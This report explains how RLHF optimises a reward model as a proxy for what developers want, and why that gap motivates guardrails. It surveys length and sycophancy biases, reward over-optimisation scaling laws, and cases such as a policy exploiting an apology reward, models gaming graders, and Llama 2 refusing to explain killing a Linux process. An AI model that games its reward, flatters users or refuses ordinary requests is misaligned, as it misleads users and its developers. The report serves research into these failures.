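# The gap between wanted behaviour and the reward optimised in RLHF, and why it creates a need for guardrails

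## What developers want from a model and what RLHF optimises

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on human judgements of their answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which one they will choose, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The method became widely known with ChatGPT. Developers still use it as one stage of post-training, the work they do on a model between its initial training on a large body of text and its release.

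Developers want a model in a product to behave in ways that real users find useful and acceptable, which is the true objective. Nobody can write this down as a formula, so training maximises a measurable substitute, called the proxy objective or proxy. In RLHF, the proxy is usually the score from the predictor, called a reward model.

The RLHF Book, a textbook by the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert, gives two possible chatbot answers to a question about how to sleep better. One is a single sentence recommending a regular bedtime, no late caffeine, and a quiet, dark bedroom. The other has a title, a stated goal, a numbered list for tonight, a bulleted list for every day, a rule of thumb formatted like a line of code, and a suggestion to see a clinician if the trouble persists. Lambert presents the second as the kind of answer people now expect, and it is probably better for many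 users. But someone reading on a phone at three in the morning might well prefer the single sentence. The annotators who compare the two answers for the training data are not in that situation. If they mostly choose the longer answer, the reward model will give high scores to length and headings, and training will produce more of both, regardless of what a user needs.

### How the score comes about

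The standard RLHF recipe comes from InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from its earlier model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the recipe step by step.

RLHF starts with supervised fine-tuning, because a pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labellers to write good answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning trains a policy, which for a language model is a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The fine-tuned model is the starting policy, and it later serves as the reference policy against which developers measure change.

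Labellers next ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, so the roughly 33,000 prompts in this stage produced a lot of data. Comparing responses is also easier than writing them. *Specifying objectives in RLHF*, Lambert's Interconnects notes on a talk by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, reports that Schulman gave this as a reason for RLHF's surprising success.

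The developers then train the reward model on those pairs. It takes in a prompt and a response and puts out one number. To turn numbers into predicted choices it uses the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised for contests between players, much as a chess rating turns a gap in points into a chance of winning:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

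Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two responses to it, r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula assigns high probability to the choices labellers made. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, observe that it is not obvious why a model of contests between players should be the right way to turn comparisons of text into rewards.

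The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they shifted the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero. Labellers would probably prefer a response that scores 3 to one that scores 1, but the scores don't show whether either response is fit to show to a customer.

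The last stage is the reinforcement learning itself. The policy receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely, in small steps. InstructGPT went through this on about 31,000 customer prompts that carried no human labels, so at this stage the reward model alone did the grading. The quantity that training maximises is

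E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π, π_ref)

where π is the policy, π_ref is the reference policy, and E is the average over prompts x from the training set and responses y that the policy writes to them. The second part is a penalty for change. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference policy's:

KL(π, π_ref) = E[log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

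with π(y | x) the probability that the policy gives to response y. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the policy puts its weight on responses that the reference policy would rarely have produced. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The weight λ (many papers write β) sets the price of each nat. At λ = 0 training chases the score alone, and at a very large λ the policy barely moves.

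The textbook objective therefore already includes a penalty that limits how far the policy is optimised for reward. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gave two reasons for this penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response, and it keeps the policy's output similar to the text the reward model was trained on. The final version of InstructGPT added a term that rewarded the policy for continuing to predict ordinary text well, because RLHF had made the policy worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation.

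### The distance between the aim and the score

Ouyang and colleagues wanted a model that was helpful, honest and harmless, but their main measure was labellers' preference. They noted that labellers could misread what a user wanted, because they had not written the prompts themselves. They also told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". They did not use the second ordering for the training data because doing so raised design questions they were not ready to settle.

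The team had the most trouble with harm. Early in the project, labellers marked whether a response was potentially harmful, but the team dropped the question because answering it took too much guessing about how someone would use the text. A toxic paragraph is a failure in a customer chatbot but useful to somebody building a toxicity detector. More careful labelling would not fully solve this problem, because the reward model receives only the prompt and the response, and part of what makes behaviour good or bad in a product lies outside them.

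RLHF improved the models despite this gap. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time, and they preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. An argument for guardrails based on the gap has to account for the fact that optimising the proxy made the models much better, at least as far as these developers optimised it.

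### How hard to push

Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process maximises the proxy. Developers can measure it in training steps or in KL divergence from the reference policy. Best-of-n sampling applies it without training, by drawing n responses to a prompt, scoring each with the reward model, and showing the user only the top one. This method is crude, but it can beat reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that for WebGPT, a question-answering model that browsed the web, best-of-64 did better than the version trained with reinforcement learning.

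Best-of-n also makes nats easier to picture. If a sampler discards responses until it draws one from a chosen set, the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of the chance that a single draw lands in that set, so keeping only the best 5% gives about 3 nats. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.6 nats for n = 4, about 3.2 for n = 64, and 10 for n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning can go much further than best-of-n with any practical n. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare optimisation pressure across methods.

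In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, warned that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a paraphrase that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern published in 1997. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) write in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that people now use the term for cases where someone optimises a metric so heavily that further optimisation is useless or harmful.

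Goodhart's older wording fits RLHF better than the popular one. It describes a correlation that held under certain conditions and a policy that changes those conditions. The popular wording sounds as if a measure fails as soon as anyone aims at it, and InstructGPT is a counterexample. Steele stresses in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the correlation can be real and still depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. A reward model relies on a correlation of this kind, because among the responses that labellers compared, those with certain features really were better on the whole. Reinforcement learning then changes which responses the language model writes.

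Over-optimisation occurs when the proxy score keeps rising while the true objective falls. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does well on them but badly on fresh examples of the same task. A developer can detect overfitting by testing the model on held-out data. An over-optimised policy, however, can write high-scoring responses to prompts it has never seen, because it has learned to satisfy a flawed measure that generalises to new prompts. In Lambert's words, "the metric itself was never quite right", so held-out prompts will not reveal the problem as long as the same reward model scores the responses.

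That distinction is clear for the policy but less so for the reward model, which can itself overfit the comparisons it was trained on or predict poorly on unfamiliar text. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on more data held up better when policies were optimised against them, which suggests that generalisation plays a part. The policy is optimised for the wrong metric, and the metric may be wrong partly because the reward model generalised badly.

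### Guardrails, in a broad sense

In this report, a guardrail is any limit that stops or overrides behaviour that maximising the proxy alone would have produced. This is wider than the everyday product meaning, a filter that blocks a bad answer, because a filter is only one way to deal with the gap. Some guardrails are training constraints, which act while the model is still learning. The KL penalty above is the standard example. Others are release guardrails, which act on or around the finished model, such as a test before launch, a written rule, a filter or a rollback to an earlier version.

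A term in a loss function and a decision to withdraw a product both count as guardrails here because each brings in something other than a higher reward-model score. But a company might want a filter for reasons unrelated to the proxy, such as the law or users with bad intentions. The existence of a guardrail is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the gap made it necessary.

### Where the framing comes from

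RLHF for language models was developed partly to replace a poor proxy. Researchers who trained models to summarise text used to rely on ROUGE, an automatic score of how closely a summary matches one written by a person. Stiennon and colleagues considered ROUGE a rough proxy for quality and replaced it with a reward model trained on human comparisons. The reward model was still a proxy, but it was closer to the goal, since people judged summaries optimised for it to be better than summaries optimised for ROUGE.

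Schulman turned this into a general way of looking at RLHF in an invited talk at the International Conference on Machine Learning, *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Schulman, 2023). The abstract describes how developers optimise a "locally-valid approximation" in place of a true objective that is hard to compute. It presents RLHF as a chain of such approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what developers wanted and what they get. The most important part of this description is "locally-valid", which means that the proxy is good in some places.

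Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, built on the talk and named the problem objective mismatch. They borrowed the term from a branch of robotics and control in which a system learns to predict its surroundings and then plans with those predictions. In that field, the most accurate predictor does not always produce the best plans. They wrote that RLHF developers treat the reward model, the policy, and the tests they run on the result as linked, though no equation links them. Engineers tend to assume that a model is improving as long as its reward is going up, but Lambert and Calandra pointed out that nobody had shown this. They thought the mismatch was a problem to solve, but in a later textbook chapter Lambert calls over-optimisation unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is itself a learned model.

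In August 2024, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI, called the reward model "just a vibe check", a proxy for what looks good to human raters (quoted in Willison 2024). He warned that developers cannot run RLHF for long before the model finds ways to game it. He contrasted RLHF with the training of AlphaGo, which improved by playing games of Go that somebody won. The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's secret ingredient may be holding back LLM* recounts his argument that if AlphaGo's makers had used RLHF, people would have compared board positions and picked the one they liked, perhaps 100,000 times, and the program would have learned to reach positions that look good. Karpathy then asked what would count as winning when a model summarises an article or tells a joke.

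Developers have since moved much of their training to automatic checks where these exist, such as tests that a program must pass. Lambert reports in *Lecture 9* of his course that models trained this way also exploit graders and test harnesses, so the concern that first arose with reward models still applies.

### The argument in five claims

1. No one can score the true objective directly. It depends on who is asking and on what they do with the answer, and training needs a number for every response.
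2. The proxy tracks the true objective only on the kind of responses that went into building it.
3. Optimisation moves the policy to where the two differ. A response can score highly because it is good or because the score is wrong about it, and maximisation favours both alike.
4. Beyond some point quality falls, although the score is still rising. Where that point lies, and whether there must be one, depends on what the errors in the proxy look like.
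5. So developers need limits from outside the score. The score keeps climbing after quality has peaked, which means that even a decision to stop training early has to rest on some other evidence.

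## What the reward model leaves out or gets wrong

Schulman's chain of approximations runs from users' needs through the developer's guidelines, the raters' choices and the fitted score to the developer's tests. Different things are lost at each step.

### From a user's need to a number

Developers have to collect preference data before they know who will use the model and for what. Lambert and Calandra note that the data cover a closed set of cases that does not match the end users. Developers give raters guidelines on which styles or values to put first, which are supposed to make up for this mismatch, but the guidelines can be mistaken too. Llama 2 Chat, which Meta released in 2023, became notorious for refusing to explain how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a running program. Lambert argues that blaming the training method for such refusals is inaccurate, because the team's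 data guidelines helped set the balance between caution and usefulness. Even a reward model that fitted those guidelines perfectly would have reproduced the problem.

Raters work in a controlled setting and rarely have to use the responses they compare. A rater comparing two bread recipes, for example, can tell which is clearer but won't find out which one works without baking the bread.

Raters choose between two responses, and each choice contains very little information. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on several language models. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that, as of its last update, it was Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that it is always good to check the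 latest sources. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer, which was more up to date, longer and more cautious. Any of these features would explain the choice, and only other comparisons, in which the responses differ in some of these features but not others, can separate them.

The reward model then turns many such choices into one number per response. Suppose that 60% of users strongly prefer the long answer about sleep from Lambert's textbook and 40% strongly prefer the single sentence. Their choices produce the same totals as if everyone slightly preferred the long one. In both cases the Bradley–Terry formula scores the long answer ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points, higher, and training pushes the policy to write long answers for everyone. Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as noisy, subjective and different from one annotator to the next, and a single score averages over all of this.

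Finally, the developer tests the trained policy, often on a fixed set of prompts with another language model as judge. Lambert writes in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* that preference tuning reliably raises scores on chat tests of this kind, such as AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, but that performance in real use does not improve in proportion. Different tests can also give conflicting results. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Its win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 15.8% to 25.6%, while its MT-Bench score fell slightly, from 6.4 to 6.3.

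### Three errors, and three parts built separately

Lambert's lecture lists three sources of error from Schulman's talk. Approximation error arises when the reward model cannot fit people's preferences perfectly, as when a single score has to represent two groups with opposite preferences. Estimation error arises when the reward model overfits its training comparisons and learns chance patterns in them. Optimisation error arises when the policy is trained too hard against the reward model's score. Lambert's textbook calls it an open question which of these errors causes which failure in finished models. The answer would matter in practice because more data should reduce estimation error but would do little for approximation error.

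The first two errors are measured against the raters' preferences. If raters like longer answers, a reward model that favours length makes neither error, but the developer may still not want longer answers. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) think that excessive agreement with users also comes from the preferences themselves, and that better reward modelling would reproduce it. Researchers have not settled which of RLHF's problems can be fixed. The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper et al., 2023) sorted them into fundamental and tractable ones, and Lambert wrote in Interconnects that he would have swapped many of the labels.

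Lambert and Calandra trace objective mismatch to the links between the reward model, policy and evaluation, which developers build separately. Developers judge a reward model by how well it predicts raters' choices on comparisons held back from training. In practice the best accuracy is often 60–75%, where chance would give 50%. Raters disagree among themselves, so no reward model could reach 100%, and Lambert and Calandra say researchers still need to find out how high accuracy can go. Accuracy may also be the wrong measure, because it is an average over ordinary pairs of responses, whereas reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards the responses that score highest.

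Engineers can unknowingly worsen the mismatch between reward model and policy. Large models often train unstably, so teams spend extra computing power looking for a run in which reward climbs smoothly. Lambert and Calandra warn that this makes a mismatch more likely, because the reward model that is easiest to optimise is not necessarily the one that tracks quality. Direct preference optimisation avoids this mismatch by training the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it doesn't fix problems with the choice of preference data or tests.

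### How a slight taste for length becomes a steady reward

Suppose two answers are equally good, one is 100 words longer, and raters pick the longer one 55% of the time. Few people would call this a strong bias. In 20 such comparisons, the longer answer would win 11 times. To reproduce the 55%, the Bradley–Terry formula needs a score difference of

r(long) − r(short) = ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.2

The raters were close to indifferent and preferred the shorter answer in almost half of the pairs, but the fitted score is always 0.2 points higher for the longer answer.

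Suppose the reward model adds 0.2 points for every extra 100 words, and that raters choose a correct answer over one with a subtle mistake only 65% of the time, because they often miss the mistake. Correctness is then worth ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.6 points. An answer that contains the mistake but is 400 words longer gains 0.8 points for length, loses 0.6 for the mistake, and beats the correct answer by 0.2. Raters may never have compared two answers that differed by 400 words, in which case the 0.8 points are an extrapolation. A real reward model's score would not rise in a straight line with length, and with enough very long answers in the data, the gain per word would presumably shrink, since readers get tired.

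Training then strengthens the bias. In the idealised formula that Shapira and colleagues use for training with a KL penalty, training multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/λ) and rescales the results. With λ = 0.1, a policy that started out writing the short and the long answer equally often would end up writing the long one 88% of the time, although raters preferred it only 55% of the time.

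### Length and other surface features

Raters do prefer longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects published evidence that length systematically distorts human preference judgements and that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight skew already present in the data. According to Lambert, average users like longer, complete answers because they seem more thorough and trustworthy. Those users are often right, since a longer answer may contain more information. Finding a length bias in the reward model therefore requires cases where the extra words add nothing.

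*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models for length bias using school mathematics problems. For each problem, a language model wrote a short correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer of about the same length, and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model without a length bias should pick either correct answer over the incorrect one equally often. The oldest model, built on the language model DeBERTa, did no better than chance with the short correct answer but picked the padded one at a high rate, so it was apparently responding to length and hardly at all to the mathematics. Several newer models gave padded answers lower scores, probably because their developers had curated the training data to counter length bias.

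*PIKA* (2025), a paper on synthetic training data, found a milder effect in 5,000 prompts with five responses each. The chosen responses were on average 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, and the longest of the five won on 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. The correlation between length and score was 0.31, which the paper takes as a sign that length is not the dominant factor. But that figure pools all the prompts, and some questions call for longer answers. The more relevant measure for training is whether a longer answer to the same question scores higher. Fein and colleagues measured this with 64 responses to each prompt, and the correlation averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across their five reward models. Length bias in recent reward models is therefore probably small, and it may favour either longer or shorter answers. Whether a small bias does harm depends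 on how strongly training optimises the reward.

The same experiments found a larger problem with how reward models treat expressions of uncertainty. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer, the reward models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged. A developer who wants a model to admit uncertainty but trains it with one of these reward models would be discouraging it from doing so.

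### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowdworkers' comparisons that Anthropic had used to train its assistants. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A simple statistical model using these features correctly predicted the crowdworkers' choices on 71.3% of the pairs held back for testing. This was about as good as a reward model with 52 billion parameters, so the features captured much of what a far larger model had learned.

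Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response raters preferred, though not always the best. Its effect was modest, since no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also raised that chance. This is consistent with raters liking both truth and agreement, which becomes a problem when a response cannot offer both.

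Agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault, but the 2023 analysis did not separate agreement with correct users from agreement with mistaken ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) separated them by using a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each response went along with it. The paper covered three datasets: HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two models and vote; and Community Alignment, which was built to capture diverse values.

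| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred response more agreeable | Preferred response less agreeable | Gap in points | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of user | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the site | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

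In the remaining comparisons the two responses were equally agreeable, which was the most common outcome everywhere. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the gaps are weak and often largest where agreement was appropriate, which is evidence against the simple account that people reward flattery and models learn it. But the last column shows that when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Arena voters strongly favoured the more agreeable response, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. What raters reward seems to depend a good deal on who they are and what the developer has asked them to do.

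Reward models seem to favour agreement with a user's mistakes more than the people they learned from do. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on questions each could answer correctly, but added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models sided with the user on 24% to 63% of the questions. For each of many prompts, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 responses that endorsed a user's false belief and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. The endorsements scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

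These figures are not directly comparable with the table, but a weak human bias could plausibly become stronger in the reward model. If most users in the data are right, raters will have good reason to reward agreement, and the reward model may learn to reward agreement in general. Consistent with this, when Fein and colleagues tried to remove the tendency from the models' internal representations, they could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing some other problem.

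Raters' bias towards agreement does not always carry over to the reward model, though. Shapira and colleagues show that the outcome depends on the log-odds of raters choosing an agreeing response over a correcting one, averaged over all such pairs, so a few strong rejections can outweigh many mild preferences. If raters pick the agreeing response 60% of the time on nine pairs out of ten, and only 1% of the time on the tenth, where the agreement is outrageous, the log-odds are about +0.41 for each of the nine and −4.6 for the tenth. The average is slightly negative, so the reward favours correction. This holds exactly only if the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' behaviour, but it suggests that a developer can reduce the bias somewhat by including flagrant cases in the data.

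### A reward for apologising

Huang and colleagues describe a training run in which the reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy kept exploiting this for inflated rewards, and the run collapsed. They present the case as a brief illustration without figures, so it shows how such a failure can happen but not how often.

They don't trace where the association came from. It may have begun with good judgement. An assistant that admits a mistake and fixes it deserves a higher score than one that insists it was right, and a modest number of such comparisons might be enough to link apologies with quality. Raters comparing ordinary responses would have had little chance to break the link, because hardly any ordinary model apologises in reply to everything. Huang and colleagues note that errors of this kind get worse during training, because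 the reward model stays fixed while the policy changes.

### What a comparison of two answers hardly registers

Even a reward model that predicted raters' choices perfectly would miss some of what a product needs. Rare but severe failures are the clearest case. If one response in 10,000 contained a dangerous error, InstructGPT's labellers, who ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts, would have seen between 13 and 30 of them. A product that generates a million responses a day would produce 100 such errors daily. A single comparison also doesn't record how bad the losing answer was, so a dangerous answer and a dull one look the same in the data if each loses to a good one. If both answers in a comparison contain the same error, the comparison provides no information about it.

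The reward model also handles long conversations poorly. Lambert and Calandra explain that in the usual set-up, the policy takes only one action for each prompt, which is to write the whole response. The prompt can include earlier turns of a conversation, but the score takes no account of later ones. If a response flatters a user early on and makes it harder to contradict them an hour later, that later effect does not lower its score. The score also ignores anything that happens after the chat ends, such as a program that fails a month later or a letter that the user should not have sent.

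The reward model can also miss what the business deploying the model wants. A bank may want its assistant to avoid investment advice, and it can write that into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. Developers can include such instructions in their comparisons so that raters can check whether a response obeys them. But developers cannot foresee what every business will want, and raters cannot check expectations that nobody wrote down. Other material that a product adds to the prompt can also change the model's behaviour. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points.

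### The Llama 4 leaderboard episode

Developers can also optimise for the evaluations that are supposed to catch what the reward model misses. When Meta launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised that one of them, Maverick, had a rating of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, which put it in second place. According to Lambert, that rating belonged to an "experimental chat version" tuned for Arena voters, which wrote long, relentlessly enthusiastic answers full of emoji. The Maverick that people could download behaved very differently and had a reasonable tone. The released model later ranked far down the site's list, and LMArena, which runs the site, changed its policies.

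The voters were expressing their own preferences, so this was not a case of paid raters misjudging the public. But they were comparing answers side by side, which is different from working with one assistant every day. Meta released a different model, which suggests that it did not consider the voters' favourite the best product, though it may have had other reasons. Arena voters also do not always reward gushing. Lambert notes that many people think the earlier Llama 3 did well there because its personality was more succinct and clever than its rivals'. He also argues that style is part of what users value, and that a model that is more fun to use gives them a real benefit.

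### Signals from real users

An obvious remedy is to learn from the product's users, who can press a thumbs-up button and who also leave implicit signals, such as asking for a new answer, closing the tab or writing an angry message. Interconnects compares this with recommender systems, which already learn from user behaviour. Learning from users would deal with the mismatch between paid raters and customers and bring in prompts that no developer had thought of. Lambert and Calandra cite Schulman's account of how OpenAI retrained ChatGPT's reward models on user data to reduce evasiveness and verbosity. Each round let users reject habits that the previous round had produced, which a fixed dataset does not allow.

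Users' approval is still a proxy. Someone who asks a factual question usually can't tell whether the answer is right, and someone who closes a tab may be satisfied or fed up. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the response, as with product feedback, because a user who holds a false belief will tend to prefer the answer that shares it. The evidence is mixed. The large gap for Arena voters on invalid moral claims fits the conjecture, but HH-RLHF shows only a small gap on the same kind of claim, even though its crowdworkers judged as if the requests were their own. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which became notorious for flattery, was trained with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of its rewards.

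Where a developer can observe outcomes, they would be a better signal than approval. A company that runs a customer-service assistant can check whether the customer had to come back with the same problem, which measures what the company wants much more closely than a thumbs-up does. The developer of a general assistant doesn't see the outcome of most conversations. For those, user feedback would probably correct many of the mistakes that users can notice, but leave the others in place.

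## What happens to quality as optimisation continues

To find out how much harm a reward model's errors do as optimisation pressure grows, researchers have to measure the true objective repeatedly while the policy changes. This is expensive with human judges, because quality changes only slightly between measurements and detecting a slight change takes many comparisons. Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a large reward model in place of people.

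### A reward model in place of the labellers

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as its "gold" reward model, treating its score as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. A tenth of the pairs were set aside for testing, and the rest were used to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Each proxy therefore had the same kind of evidence about the gold model that an ordinary reward model has about people, a list of choices between responses.

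They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and scored the responses with both the proxy and the gold model. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and set the KL penalty to zero in their main reinforcement learning runs. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

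One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a proxy of 12 million parameters, best-of-10 selected the answer "A sponge", while best-of-100 selected a sentence describing a tornado as a swirling cloud of air. The proxy scored the tornado at 0.90 and the sponge at 0.23, whereas the gold model scored the tornado at −0.34 and the sponge at 0.48. On a single prompt, the gold score jumps up and down as n grows, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in the average over many prompts.

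### The two formulas

Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas described the gold score well. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they are

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the average gain in gold score over the starting policy. The values of α and β are fitted to the data and differ between the two methods. Roughly, α describes how much quality improves as the policy moves away from its starting point, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement.

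*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) had already reported that the reward-model score rises roughly in a straight line with d for much of training, and it gives a plausible explanation for the square root. When a policy changes by a small amount, the reward should change in proportion, while the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so reward grows with the square root of KL. This explains the early part of the curve but not the later decline.

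Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trying out different ones, so a good fit to the data they already had is only weak evidence for them. They settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. They did not test the reinforcement learning formula this way, and it cannot be right very close to the starting policy, where its slope becomes infinite. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

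### Where quality peaks

Each formula gives the point at which further optimisation starts to do harm. For best-of-n, R = αd − βd², and its slope is α − 2βd. The slope is zero at

d* = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β).

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero at

d* = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd*.

Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, illustrative values that make the shape of the curve easy to see. The sample counts below come from the earlier formula, KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, which is strictly an upper limit, as Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*.

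| Samples (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Here, the highest-scoring of 22,000 responses is no better for users than the highest-scoring of six, although its reward model score would be much higher. However, the curve is fairly flat near its peak. Choosing from any number of responses between about 25 and 1,400 achieves at least 94% of the maximum gain, so a developer who knew roughly where the peak was would lose little by missing it.

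Relative to its own peak, the reinforcement learning curve falls more gently than the best-of-n curve. At twice the peak distance, best-of-n has lost its entire gain, while reinforcement learning keeps 61% of its own peak gain. But the position of the reinforcement learning peak is more sensitive to the coefficients, because α/β is in an exponent. With α = 1, quality peaks at a KL divergence of about 7 nats if β = 0.5 and about 20 nats if β = 0.4. A developer who misjudged β by a fifth would therefore be wrong about the best KL divergence by a factor of almost three. In practice, developers also have no gold score to fit the curve to.

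Reinforcement learning and best-of-n look more alike when the proxy score replaces KL divergence as the measure of optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores than best-of-n, but reached a higher peak gold score.

### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random noise in the reward model alone cannot explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the noise has half the variance of the gold score, each extra point of proxy score brings two-thirds of a point of real quality on average. The proxy overstates the improvement, but average quality still rises with the score.

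Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may keep rewarding extra length in responses much longer than any that raters compared. Gao and colleagues think that noise mainly lowers α, while failures on unfamiliar responses account for most of β. This fits the pattern in their results, but they did not test the two causes separately.

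### Larger reward models, more data and larger policies

Larger reward models were better proxies when the policy and the data were held fixed. For best-of-n, α and β changed smoothly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use a single α for every size, and only β fell as the reward model grew. According to the formula for d*, a lower β moves the peak further out and raises it, so a developer with a larger reward model can optimise for longer and gain more.

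More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Larger reward models did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass this threshold, although this contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings and may be a quirk of the experiment. Using four times as many different comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while training four times on the same comparisons instead of once made no difference.

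When Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it was better to begin with. A more capable policy could still plausibly find the reward model's mistakes sooner, since two sizes are too few to settle how policy size affects over-optimisation. Lambert lists larger policies among the ways to reduce over-optimisation, arguing that they can earn more reward while moving a smaller distance.

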